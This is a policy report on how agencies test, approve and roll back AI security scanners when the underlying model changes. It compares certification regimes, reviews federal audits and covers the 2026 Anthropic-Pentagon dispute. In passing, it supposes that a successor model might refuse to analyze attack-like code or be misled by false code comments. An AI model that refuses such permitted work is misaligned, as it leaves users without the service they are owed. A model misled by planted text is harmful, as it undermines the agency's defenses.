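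Running the old and new versions in parallel gives the best evidence because it uses the agency's real work. Staff can limit the extra reading by merging findings that both versions report. If each version reports 240 findings in a month and they share 200, programmers have 280 findings to read, 40 more than with one version. At 25 minutes each, those 40 would take about 17 hours. That is manageable for a month but wasteful as a permanent arrangement, unless the old version keeps finding serious flaws that the new one misses.

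Self-hosting gives an agency the most control over updates. An open-weight model hosted by another company can still change, whatever its license, and such models accounted for 34 of the 37 likely changes that Chauvin and colleagues found. To keep a model stable, the agency must store the file on its own machines, record its hash, and keep the serving software and settings unchanged. It still has to update that software to close security holes, and should repeat the regression test when it does. No supplier can withdraw the agency's copy, but over time the model will become out of date on programming tools and attack methods.

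Staged rollout limits the damage from faults that testing missed. An agency might move 5% of its code projects to the new version in the first week and the rest after a review. The review has to check for specific losses in performance, because a small group of users may not report them. Anthropic was already releasing changes to small groups first in 2025, and the three faults still got through. After the problems in spring 2026, it promised to run a wider set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt and to gradually roll out any change that might make the model less capable.

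How an agency should handle model updates depends on how long it can wait for them. Programmers can usually use last quarter's version of a code scanner for another month, so the agency can pin the current model and run its successor in parallel before switching. Attackers change their methods every week, so the buyer of an intrusion detector should let the seller deliver new signatures and emergency repairs immediately, and delay only replacement models until testing is complete.

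## How other approval systems handle products that change

A new model can pass all of an agency's own tests while the product's formal approval still covers only the old version. Certification bodies and regulators take several approaches to this, and one case shows how much they differ. Suppose a seller replaces the base model in its code scanner with a successor from the same supplier. The scanner runs on the same servers and does the same job. As in the earlier example, it now finds 24 seeded flaws that the old version missed and misses 18 that the old version found.

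### Common Criteria: maintenance or re-evaluation

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating security products such as firewalls and smart cards. Laboratories test a product, and a national body then certifies one version of it. A procedure called assurance continuity extends the certificate to later versions. Common Criteria's *Assurance Continuity* (2021) describes the procedure as a way to get assured products to customers quickly and efficiently.

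The developer writes an impact analysis report, which lists the changes and their effects on the product's security. The certification body then decides whether the changes are minor or major. Minor changes go through maintenance, after which the existing certificate also covers the new version. Major changes need re-evaluation, in which a laboratory tests the affected parts again. CSEC's *Assurance Continuity* (2025), from Sweden's certification body, describes the same two routes. An agency that installs an update before either is complete is running an uncertified version, so buyers may have to choose between the certified version and the one with the latest fixes.

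IPA, the agency that runs Japan's certification scheme, allows maintenance only for changes that the developer can verify are harmless without a third-party evaluation. A developer that has used maintenance several times must also compare the newest version with the one originally certified, because small changes can add up. Maintenance doesn't extend a certificate's validity period, according to IPA's *Impact Analysis Report Preparation Guidance*.

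The result for the scanner would depend on what its certificate covers. If the certificate covers only functions such as logins and audit records, the developer could argue that the new model doesn't affect them. The scanner might then keep its certificate without anyone checking whether it still finds flaws. If the certificate covers flaw detection, the 18 lost detections would make it very hard to justify maintaining the certificate without a re-evaluation. A re-evaluation usually takes months, and Anthropic gave developers only 61 days' notice before it retired Sonnet 4.5.

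### FedRAMP: from permission to notice

FedRAMP is a GSA program that assesses the security of cloud services so that many agencies can reuse the result. Under its old process, a provider had to request government approval before making a significant change. FedRAMP (2025) quotes a 2023 estimate by BSA that these requests took 4 to 12 months. BSA's members wanted faster approvals, but FedRAMP also describes a few overburdened agency security teams holding up reviews across the government. Many providers built separate government versions of their services, which FedRAMP considers less effective and more expensive than the commercial ones.

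In an April 2025 draft, FedRAMP proposed replacing permission with notice. It argued that no single agency should be able to block improvements to a service that others share. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) opened the new process to existing providers in February 2026, and the final rules followed in June. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) divides changes into three main types:

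| Type | Notice to agencies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | None | Updating security signatures; tuning performance settings |
| Adaptive | Within 10 business days after the change | Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing federal data to new services |
| Transformative | Initial plans 30 business days before the change and final plans 10 before, then reports after completion and verification | Adding an AI capability that uses federal data in a new way, such as through another company's service |

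The provider decides which type applies, records the decision, and includes an analysis of the business or security impact in each notice. In an emergency, it can make the change first and send the notice afterwards. FedRAMP can require advance approval only under a corrective action plan or another agreement.

Replacing the scanner's model most closely resembles the adaptive example. If the seller had finished the replacement on November 2, 2026, it could have waited until November 17 to tell the agency, unless the contract included GSA's evaluation window. A move to a different model supplier would probably count as transformative. If the seller had learned of the Sonnet 4.5 retirement on September 30 and sent its initial plans the next day, it could not have started such a move until November 16, two weeks before the old model stopped working.

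The seller might also conclude that lower recall isn't a significant change. FedRAMP's draft defines a significant change, as NIST does, as one likely to "substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system". But a scanner that misses more flaws in an agency's code is no easier to break into itself. A provider could also describe the lower reasoning setting that made Claude Code worse in March 2026 as performance tuning, which doesn't require notice.

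FedRAMP weakened two protections between the draft and the final rules. The draft required an independent assessor to agree before a transformative change and the provider to submit an outline of how it would reverse the change. The final rules recommend an assessor's review only where human validation is necessary, and they don't list a rollback plan among the required information. Providers can make changes faster under the final rules, but an agency that wants a rollback plan has to require one in the contract.

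Experience with the new process is limited. FedRAMP hoped that most providers on its older authorization path would adopt it by the end of 2026. It becomes mandatory for them on January 1, 2027, with a grace period until June. A sensible first measure of success would be how often agencies read a notice and act on it.

### Continuous authorization at the Pentagon

The Department of Defense can approve a team's process for producing updates, so that each update doesn't need its own authorization. For this approval, DoD's *Continuous Authorization To Operate (cATO)* (2022) requires the system's owners to monitor its security controls continuously, respond to attacks in real time or close to it, and build software through an approved pipeline that includes security checks. The department's chief information security officer grants the approval, which has no expiry date.

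DoD's *DevSecOps Continuous Authority to Operate Evaluation Criteria* requires applicants for continuous authorization to have an existing authorization with no serious security findings. Assessors examine the team's software platform, procedures and training. The applicant must also describe and demonstrate its control gates, the checks that a new version must pass before release. If monitoring finds a problem outside the agreed limits, the security officer can revoke the continuous status. The system can then return to its original authorization if the official who granted it agrees.

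The US Department of Defense (DoD) treats a new AI model as a change within an approved system. Adding one typically requires no new authorization, according to DoD's tailoring guide for AI. The evidence from the model's own security assessment covers its source, training, scan results and security tests. The authorizing official decides whether the risk has changed enough to require a new authorization decision.

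Under continuous authorization, the scanner's new version could be used as soon as it passed the gates, possibly the same day. But the gates in DoD's criteria check whether software is secure, not how many flaws a scanner finds. A team could add its own gate that blocks any version that fails a test with seeded flaws. This would work for a scanner that the government deploys through its own pipeline, but a seller can update a hosted scanner without going through those gates.

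An Air Force software unit called Kessel Run began using continuous authorization in 2018, but the department did not formalize its requirements for everyone until 2024, according to *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a policy brief from Georgetown University. Carroll concludes that continuous authorization speeds up updates but doesn't make the first authorization easier to get. Carroll looked for data on approval times in public and internal government records and found no benchmarks, so the time saved is unknown.

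In September 2025, the department announced a broader reform of its security approvals. DoD's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct* is a one-page chart of five phases, from design to operations. Automated monitoring continues throughout the last phase, and a watch officer can disconnect a system that becomes too risky. AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, reported that the department had initially released a two-page outline and a graphic, and that a government shutdown had delayed the implementation plan and funding. In August 2026, Carroll still considered the reform too new to assess. Congress has separately ordered the department to set deadlines for authorizations and justify delays in writing.

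### Medical devices: changes approved in advance

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale, and a significant change normally requires another application. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer of an AI device get some future changes approved along with the original product. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

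Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists the three parts of a plan: a description of the planned changes, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. For example, the manufacturer of a program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from another brand of scanner. The plan would specify the new data, the test and the lowest acceptable detection rate. If the retrained version passed, the manufacturer could release it without asking the FDA again.

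Even with the plan, some modifications require a new application, and the FDA provides a flowchart for deciding which ones do (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). If the manufacturer wanted the stroke program to look for tumors as well, it would probably have to apply again.

Most of the delay therefore comes at the beginning, when the FDA reviews the plan. After that, a change covered by the plan takes only as long as the manufacturer needs to develop and test it. If the scanner were a medical device and its plan covered model replacements, the new model could go into service after a pre-agreed test. Otherwise the seller would have to apply again. It is too early to know whether devices updated under these plans perform as well as devices the FDA has reviewed a second time.

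### The EU AI Act: changes foreseen in advance

The EU AI Act requires a provider to check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market. This check is called a conformity assessment, and a "substantial modification" to the system requires a new one. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Its introductory text gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance.

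The provider makes the first judgment, though the authorities can challenge it later. For most high-risk uses, including critical infrastructure, the provider also does the assessment itself. A new assessment may therefore be much quicker than a Common Criteria re-evaluation, but it gives the buyer less independent evidence.

Most code scanners are not high-risk, so replacing the model would not trigger any of this. The seller of a high-risk tool would need a new assessment if the replacement was unplanned and, for example, left the tool less accurate than the Act requires. To avoid one, the seller could try to include model replacements in the original assessment. The Act specifically protects predetermined changes to systems that continue to learn after sale, but that wording fits poorly when the seller installs a different model, because the scanner hasn't learned anything. The general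 definition, which excludes any foreseen or planned change, gives the seller a better argument. But a regulator might decide that a promise to install "whatever model comes next" is too vague to count as a foreseen or planned change.

Under the EU AI Act, an agency that hosts a high-risk tool and replaces its model could take on the legal duties of a provider if the change is substantial. There is almost no practical experience with the Act so far, and the Commission's proposal to postpone the high-risk duties would delay that experience further.

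### One model replacement under five systems

| System | Who judges the change | Evidence | Likely result for the scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | The certification body, using the developer's report | Impact analysis; laboratory tests for a major change | Re-evaluation over several months, if the certificate covers flaw detection |
| FedRAMP | The provider | Impact analysis | Notice, up to 10 business days after the change |
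| Continuous authorization | The team's control gates; the authorizing official if the risk changes | Security scans and tests | A pre-agreed security test, possibly on the same day |
| FDA plan | The manufacturer, within limits the FDA has approved | Results of the tests in the plan | A pre-agreed performance test, or a new application if the plan doesn't cover the change |
| EU AI Act | The provider, subject to official supervision | Technical documents and test results | Nothing for most scanners; a new assessment for a high-risk tool if the change is substantial |

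FedRAMP and the Pentagon mainly judge a tool's own security, so a scanner could satisfy both while finding half as many flaws as before. The FDA also asks whether a device still works, so its plans are the most useful model for an agency that cares about the share of flaws a scanner finds.

### Planning for an unknown model

A medical-device manufacturer that retrains its own model chooses the new data and decides when to stop training. It can therefore describe the change before making it, and the FDA can judge whether the proposed tests would catch the likely failures. A company that sells a scanner built on a rented model may learn about the model's successor only weeks before it has to switch. It cannot describe the successor's training data or weaknesses two years in advance, so a plan for the scanner has to rely much more on testing.

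This is a serious objection, because a test can miss a weakness that nobody expected. A new model might find every seeded flaw but rely on false comments that its predecessor ignored, or refuse to analyze code that looks like an attack. An intrusion detector that can cut connections should therefore not switch to a new model automatically when that model passes a fixed test.

A plan can still require the seller to keep the same host, permissions and data flows even when the model changes. A code scanner is also a fairly safe product to start with, since programmers review its findings and a rule-based scanner can run alongside it. Of the alternatives, full re-approval could take longer than the supplier's notice period, and notice alone provides no evidence that the scanner still works. The FDA's approach therefore suits a code scanner, but an agency would have to adapt it in several ways.

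Under an FDA plan, the manufacturer tests its own changes, and the agency can inspect its records and take legal action against it. A buyer has only the powers in its contract, so it should run the decisive tests itself. It should also have an official read the results before the new version goes into service, because nobody could review that version when the plan was written.

Rollback is also harder for a scanner's seller. A manufacturer that owns its model can restore the previous version at any time, but the seller can do so only until its supplier retires the old model, after which the agency needs a fallback.

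The agency also has to prevent small losses from adding up. Suppose a scanner starts with 80% recall, and each new version may score up to three percentage points below the last. After four replacements, its recall could be 68% even though every version had passed. Japan's rule for repeated maintenance suggests a remedy, which is to compare each version with the first approved one as well as the previous one. The agency can do this even when the original model is no longer available, if it has kept the test cases and results.

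### Outline of a change plan for a code scanner

The figures below are examples, and the seeded tests follow the methods described earlier.

1. **Permitted changes.** The seller may replace the base model with another from the same supplier on the same approved host, and adjust the prompts and filters to suit it.
2. **Changes that need a new approval.** These include a new supplier or host, access to more of the agency's data, permission to edit code, and any new use, such as closing findings without human review.
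3. **Notice.** The seller tells the agency about a planned replacement within two business days of learning of it, and delivers a working version at least 30 days before the old model's retirement.
4. **Required tests.** The agency runs the old and new versions five times on its permanent regression set and on 200 seeded flaws that neither has processed before. It also checks for false alarms, repeats old attacks and verifies the tool's permissions.
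5. **Pass marks.** On average, the new version finds at least 142 of the 200 new flaws and raises at most 12 false alarms in 10,000 functions. It loses no more than three dangerous flaws that the old version found reliably. On the regression set, its recall is no more than five percentage points below that of the first approved version.
6. **Decision.** A named official accepts the version, accepts it with a fallback, or refuses it within three working days of receiving the results. Silence does not count as acceptance.
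7. **Rollback.** The seller keeps the old version ready for 30 days after the switch, or until its model retires if that comes first. It restores the old version within one working day if the new one fails a weekly regression test or the agency confirms a serious bypass. Once the old model has retired, the agency uses a rule-based scanner and has people review the riskiest files.
8. **Expiry.** The plan ends after two years or four model replacements, whichever comes first. The agency then reviews the marks and repeats the full acceptance test.

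Emergency repairs would still follow a faster route. A seller could use that route to avoid the tests, so the contract should say that a supplier's scheduled retirement of a model does not count as an emergency.

An agency can try the plan on two existing models before relying on it. The seller would run the scanner with its current base model and with an older one that is still available, and the agency would apply the pass marks as if the older model were the replacement. If the older version passes but programmers see that it misses important flaws, the marks are too low or the test contains the wrong flaws. The trial would also show whether staff can finish the work in 30 days.

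## What audits and early government use have shown

To judge a replacement model, an agency needs a record of how well the tool worked with the old one. Over the past decade, US auditors have examined several large security programs, most of them built without AI. Agencies could usually report how much they had installed or how fast it ran, but seldom how often it was right. There are even fewer published figures for the first government uses of frontier models, the most capable AI models available.

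### EINSTEIN

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs an intrusion-detection system called EINSTEIN on traffic between civilian agencies and the internet. GAO's *Information Security* (2016) puts its projected cost at about $5.7 billion through fiscal 2018. At the time of the audit, 228 sensors compared traffic with about 2,300 active signatures. The sensors had no statistical model of normal traffic, so an attack that matched no signature could pass unnoticed.

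GAO's auditors used records and interviews and did not stage attacks. They asked DHS to show which known vulnerabilities its signatures covered. The signatures gave at least some coverage of 29 of 489 vulnerabilities (about 6%) in five common programs, including Internet Explorer and Microsoft Office. Coverage ranged from 1.2% for one program to 80% for another.

DHS officials replied that they had focused the system on foreign governments' hackers and expected agencies' own detectors to handle common flaws. The audit partly supports them, because the signatures covered 8 of 12 advanced threats reasonably well and the other 4 in part. The 6% also doesn't measure the share of attacks the system would catch, since attackers use some vulnerabilities constantly and others never. But officials acknowledged that many agencies' own detectors probably had more signatures than EINSTEIN, so EINSTEIN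 may have added little protection. A buyer of a second AI detector could likewise gain little beyond what the first already catches.

GAO also asked the people who received the warnings what they thought of them. DHS had records of sending 74 notices to five agencies in fiscal 2014, but the agencies had records of only 56. They judged those 56 as follows:

| Agencies' judgment | Notices |
|---|---|
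| Timely and useful | 31 |
| Not timely or useful | 10 |
| False positive | 7 |
| Unrelated to EINSTEIN's intrusion detection | 7 |
| Apparent duplicate | 1 |

Without the last two rows, 41 of 48 notices were apparently real, a respectable precision of about 85%. But DHS analysts had presumably removed some false alarms before sending the notices, so the sensors' own precision may have been lower. Only 55% of the 56 notices were timely and useful. The sample does not measure recall.

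Most of these judgments never reached DHS. DHS asked for feedback on 36 of the 56 notices and received it on 15, and agencies volunteered comments on another 10. A supplier that gets feedback on fewer than half of its warnings will have trouble noticing when an update raises the false-alarm rate.

DHS reported that EINSTEIN monitored 88.5% of the internet traffic of 23 agencies, and that analysts sent 87% of 297 notices within 30 minutes. Neither figure measured how many serious attacks the system detected. The second figure was also poorly documented. It included 24 notices to five agencies, and DHS could not show that it had sent 12 of them.

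Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson said EINSTEIN had "proven invaluable to identify significant incidents", according to The Washington Times (2016). EINSTEIN may well have caught serious intrusions, but DHS had no figures on how many it missed or how many the agencies would have caught without it.

GAO made nine recommendations and had closed them all by 2019. Some led to practical changes, such as a standard notice that tells agencies how to give feedback. Three asked only for a study; GAO closed the one on detecting unusual traffic, for example, once DHS had determined that such detection would be feasible. GAO also accepted DHS's new performance measures, but the example it gives, the time needed to combine related events, is again a measure of speed. When an audit database lists a problem as "closed", a buyer should check whether the agency fixed it or only studied it.

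### Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation

DHS's Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation program, which began in 2012, gives agencies tools that list the hardware and software on their networks and check them for known vulnerabilities and unsafe settings. Each agency sees the results on its own dashboard, and CISA runs a federal dashboard that draws on all of them. GAO has put the cost at around $10 billion through 2031.

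GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2020) examined the program at the Federal Aviation Administration, the Indian Health Service and the Small Business Administration. All three agencies had generally installed the tools, but none had met all the key requirements. At one agency, the tools gave about 40% of the devices at least two identifiers, so they appeared in the inventory more than once. The contractors who installed the tools were partly responsible, and the agencies complained that they could not work directly with the contractors to resolve problems.

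Duplicate inventory records can make a network look safer than it is. Suppose an agency has 1,000 machines and 100 of them lack an important patch. If 400 of the patched machines appear twice, the dashboard shows 100 unpatched machines out of 1,400, or about 7% instead of 10%. An AI tool that ranks risks from this inventory will start from the wrong figure even if its model is good.

In May 2025, the Indian Health Service was still working on two of the three recommendations it had received in 2020, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025). GAO has since closed all 15 recommendations from the earlier review.

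Missing data was also a problem. An inspector general's audit found that DHS's own dashboard held less than half of the required data on network assets in March 2020, FedScoop reported. Late that year, investigators discovered the SolarWinds breach, in which attackers hid malicious code in a routine software update. CISA still lacked some of the agency data it needed for the federal dashboard, according to FCW's *CISA still has work to do to fix agency weaknesses* (2023), though officials later reported progress.

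For its 2025 review, GAO surveyed 23 civilian agencies, interviewed officials and read program documents. It concluded that the program had met two of its four goals and partly met the others:

| Goal | GAO's conclusion | What agencies reported |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce exposure to known vulnerabilities and unsafe settings | Met | 22 of 23 found the program helpful |
| Improve response to incidents | Met | 14 of 23 saw at least some improvement |
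| Show the state of security across government | Partly met | 21 of 23 had not fully installed the network-security and data-protection tools |
| Simplify security reporting | Partly met | 4 said it helped automate reports; 7 said data errors caused extra manual work |

The survey is good evidence that agencies value the tools, but weaker evidence that the tools prevented intrusions, because it records officials' opinions rather than how quickly agencies fixed vulnerabilities before and after getting the tools. Several agencies blamed slow installation on a lack of guidance. GAO made four new recommendations, which covered that guidance and the data errors, among other things. All four were open when GAO last reported on them in June 2025.

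DHS pays to install the program's tools, but the agencies pay to operate and maintain them afterwards. An agency that accepts an AI scanner on similar terms should budget for model fees, repeat tests and staff time before the central funding ends.

### DHS's AI for cybersecurity

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) was directly about AI but covered very little of it. DHS's 2022 inventory listed 21 uses of AI, two of them for cybersecurity. Both belonged to a CISA service that shares threat information with companies and foreign partners. One scored how well other sources supported a report, and the other looked for personal information in the reports.

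In July 2023, CISA staff told GAO that the scoring tool was not AI. DHS's technology office said it had listed the tool in the public inventory because it met the broad definition in an executive order, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. The tool was still listed that November. GAO treated the listing as an error, but the two offices may have used different definitions. Agencies need to settle whether a tool is AI before they buy it, because that determines whether OMB's rules for AI purchases apply.

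That left one tool for GAO to review. It flags possible names, account numbers and other personal details, and an analyst decides whether to remove them before CISA shares the report. The tool protects privacy but does not find software flaws or intruders. GAO compared CISA's management of the tool with 11 practices from GAO's AI framework. CISA fully followed four, partly followed five, and did not follow the two on data. It had not documented where the data used to develop the tool came from or assessed whether that data was reliable.

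This was an audit of management, not of accuracy, so it cannot show how much personal information the tool missed. The follow-up was more useful. Between September 2024 and January 2025, CISA produced the following, and GAO closed all eight recommendations:

- measures that include the number of detections, the rate of false ones and the time from detection to sharing
- written procedures for testing the tool and correcting failures
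- a monitoring plan that combines manual and automatic tests
- a document that traces the data, and an assessment of its reliability

CISA also tests the tool with sample personal details in various formats. Like a test with seeded flaws, this can measure both recall and false alarms. GAO's account includes no scores, so outsiders know only that CISA now measures errors. Still, CISA built most of a basic testing program within a year of the audit, which is encouraging for other agencies starting from almost nothing.

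### Mythos Preview and section 2 of the executive order

Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to selected organizations in spring 2026 through Project Glasswing. CISA was not in the first group, even though it helps protect civilian agencies' networks. It received full access in June, according to two anonymous sources in Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*. The export restriction later that month applied to newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

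When CISA got access to the model, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had not yet set clear parameters for its use. Federal technology leaders had also complained privately that the office had not adequately briefed them on how to scan for vulnerabilities with it. OMB's process for buying AI requires an agency to define its requirement and test the product before using it, but CISA apparently received one of the most powerful scanning models before anyone had decided what it was for.

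Useful parameters could have briefly stated which code the model may read, who confirms its findings, where staff keep the list of unrepaired flaws, and what would count as success. CISA could also have tested the model and an ordinary scanner on the same 50 flaws that programmers had already fixed. The test would have taken a few weeks and given other agencies better evidence than Anthropic's own account.

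The White House had ordered broader access on June 2, in section 2 of Executive Order 14409:

| Who | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, and the committee for national security systems | Give priority to defending their systems | 30 days |
| CISA | Issue binding directives to speed up the defense of civilian systems; expand programs for AI-enabled defensive tools; help agencies, states and infrastructure operators get such tools | 30 days |
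| Treasury, with the NSA and CISA | Form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | 30 days |
| OMB | Look for grant money for AI that detects vulnerabilities | 30 days |
| Office of Personnel Management | Expand hiring routes for cybersecurity specialists | 60 days |

The tools that CISA helps others obtain can include covered frontier models, and the order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that should benefit. These organizations often have few security staff. A hospital with one network administrator gains little from a list of 300 flaws unless someone helps fix them, but the order's hiring measure is for federal staff. Section 2 also does not require anyone to measure whether any system became safer.

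### Gold Eagle

The government launched the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on July 14, 2026. It is meant to collect reports of flaws, confirm them, remove duplicates and get fixes to the people who need them. The Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, DHS and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Gold Eagle coordinates fixes but does not order companies to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

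Reports arrive through VINCE, a system at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, where software and AI models analyze and rank them. The most important go to the institute's CERT Coordination Center, which works with the affected companies on disclosure. The center also assessed the Cylance bypass in 2019.

A month after the launch, Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that a clearinghouse could do real good by confirming reports before they reach the people who maintain the software. But she also said the center lacks the money for enough analysts. Without more analysts, reports could wait weeks or months for review, and the AI stage could speed up only the part of the work that was already fast.

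The clearinghouse will also receive reports of only a fraction of the flaws. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security company Chainguard, expects researchers to keep reporting most of them directly to the software's makers and to use Gold Eagle when a case needs national coordination. Companies may also have reasons not to report flaws. In Pape's (2026) *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, a lawyer warns that a bank that reports its own vulnerabilities could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. According to GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, the program's success depends on whether companies trust it enough to share their findings.

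Moussouris also warns that a central store of unrepaired flaws would be an obvious target, because a single break-in could reveal weaknesses in many products. The clearinghouse could reduce this risk by deleting technical details once a repair is available and by limiting how many people can see the full list.

Alex Stamos, security chief of Corridor, a company that secures AI-written code, sees no need for Gold Eagle. Stamos would instead restore CISA's staff and partnerships, because Congress had already given CISA the job of telling people about vulnerabilities. Industry has its own projects, including Lightwell from IBM and Red Hat, Akrites from the Linux Foundation and Athena from Chainguard. Stamos and Lorenc both work for companies that sell security products, which may affect their views of a government service. Lorenc, however, hopes to cooperate with Gold Eagle.

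The critics see the most value in the later stages of the work. The government knows which industries foreign hackers are targeting, so it can tell a maintainer which of 20 flaws to repair first. It can also suggest temporary protection for equipment that is hard to patch, such as an old controller at a power station. Moussouris sees a smaller but more achievable benefit in stopping government agencies from duplicating each other's scans.

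### Published counts

When Mythos launched in April, Anthropic said it had uncovered thousands of flaws across every major operating system and browser, according to *Security Experts Pour Cold Water On Claude Mythos Hacking Apocalypse*, which summarizes a Reuters report. That figure comes from the supplier and doesn't show how many of the flaws were fixed. In its launch statement, the White House (2026) said Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and rank vulnerabilities, but it gave no numbers.

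The most detailed government-backed figures still come from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, where the competing systems found 25 real flaws and produced 12 patches. However, none of those systems was working for an agency on the agency's own software.

An agency that wants to know what its scanner achieves needs at least four counts:

| Count | Who should check it | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | The agency, from its own logs | Counting one flaw several times |
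| Confirmed | The software's maintainer, or a reviewer with no tie to the seller | Accepting another AI model's verdict without checking a sample |
| Severe | Someone who knows how the agency uses the software | Using a general severity score for a machine that is not connected to anything |
| Repaired | The maintainer for the patch, the agency for its installation | Counting a published patch that nobody has installed |

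A seller could truthfully advertise 5,000 discoveries even if an agency had confirmed 900 of them, judged 60 severe and installed patches for 25. Only the last two figures affect the agency's safety.

### Whether checking and repair are now the limit

Many practitioners believe AI now finds flaws faster than people can deal with them. Acting CISA director Nick Andersen called for "ruthless prioritization" at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. Cybersecurity Dive reports that many volunteers who maintain open-source software struggle to keep up with repairs. It also cites a March estimate by the security company Mandiant that patches arrived an average of seven days after attackers had a working exploit.

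The specialists disagree about how much of a problem false reports still are. Lorenc considers the worry somewhat outdated because organizations that use Mythos and similar models have become much better at recognizing bad reports. Moussouris still hopes the clearinghouse can turn "AI noise" into something useful. They may both be right, since maintainers receive reports from banks with Mythos and trained teams as well as weaker ones from amateurs with free chatbots. Neither specialist gives a count of false reports, so how much they burden maintainers remains uncertain.

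A calculation shows when each stage matters. Suppose a team has 200 hours a month and a long backlog of reports, and checking each report takes 25 minutes, as in the project-scale experiment described earlier. The table gives the number of flaws the team can check and repair in a month.

| | Half of the reports are real | 90% of the reports are real |
|---|---|---|
| Each repair takes four hours | 41 | 45 |
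| Each repair takes one hour, because AI drafts the patch | 109 | 137 |

A scanner that doubled the number of reports would not change any of these figures. If repairs are slow, even a large improvement in precision lets the team fix only four more flaws. Faster repairs help far more, and they also make precision matter more, because checking then takes a larger share of the team's time. The bottom row assumes reviewers can catch a bad patch within the hour. Many patches for DARPA's challenge flaws passed automatic checks but were wrong, so an agency should measure its own review time before relying on that row.

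The claim about repair is therefore convincing for popular open-source software, which many researchers now scan with powerful models, but much less certain for a government's own programs. Outside researchers cannot scan a state's 30-year-old benefits system without its code, and the agency may have no access to a frontier model, so nobody has looked for flaws and there is no backlog to repair.

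An agency can tell from its own records which case applies. If confirmed flaws are still unrepaired after a month, it should spend its next dollar on programmers or patching tools. If programmers repair all the confirmed flaws every week but hired attackers keep getting in through flaws the scanner missed, it needs a better scanner. If it spends most of its time rejecting reports, it should first ask the seller to reduce false alarms.

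### Results without a comparison group

Even complete counts would not show how much safer the government became. EINSTEIN produced 297 incident notices in fiscal 2014, but agencies' own detectors might have caught many of the same incidents. Of 23 agencies, 22 say a monitoring program has helped, but because all 23 took part, nobody can check what would have happened without it. Gold Eagle may pass a flaw to a maintainer after someone else has already reported it.

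The lack of a disaster is just as hard to interpret. A month after Mythos appeared, security practitioners were calling the alarm about it overblown. The model may have been less dangerous than governments feared, or it may have done little harm because Anthropic withheld it from general release and defenders used the time to repair flaws.

Moussouris wants the government to record a baseline for Gold Eagle now so that it can judge the results later. This would take little effort and be worthwhile, but a comparison of patching times before and after July 2026 would still be difficult to interpret. Models improved during the same months and the industry projects had only just started, so Gold Eagle, better models or the industry projects could have shortened patching times.

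Anthropic chose which organizations got access to Mythos Preview first in spring 2026, presumably not at random, so comparing them with organizations still waiting for it may not show how much the model helped. If the first users repaired more flaws, the reason might be that they already had better security teams.

An agency can make a fairer comparison by introducing a tool in stages. An agency with 60 code projects, for example, could pick 30 at random to use a new AI scanner for three months while the rest keep the old one, then give the new scanner to all of them. Random selection stops managers from giving the new tool to their best team. The agency would compare the two groups on the number of severe flaws repaired per 100 staff hours and the time from each report to an installed patch. It would have to count repairs to shared code separately, because those help both groups.

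This would be harder at a national clearinghouse, because officials should not withhold a warning about a severe flaw for the sake of an experiment. But they could choose at random which minor flaws receive extra help with repairs.

Successful intrusions are too rare to be the main measure in such a trial. If 2% of systems suffered a serious intrusion each year and a tool cut that to 1%, a trial would need about 2,300 systems in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a year. Few agencies could run a trial that large, but most could compare repair times, or hire testers to attack both groups and record how often the testers get in.

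## What happens when access to a model is withdrawn

An agency can measure a tool's results only while it has access to the model the tool runs on. When a supplier retires a model on schedule, customers usually get weeks of notice. But in 2026, the US government twice cut off access to Anthropic's models, and some users had only hours to prepare.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That fall, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses", according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance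 of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. The Pentagon replied that it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command", as Fortune (2026) reported. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth said he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems.

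A Pentagon memo written a few days later warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The company showed that it could not reach the copies running on Pentagon systems, and the government did not rebut the evidence. The government then relied on the narrower risk that Anthropic might deliver a sabotaged update. Any supplier could do that, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new model before approving it.

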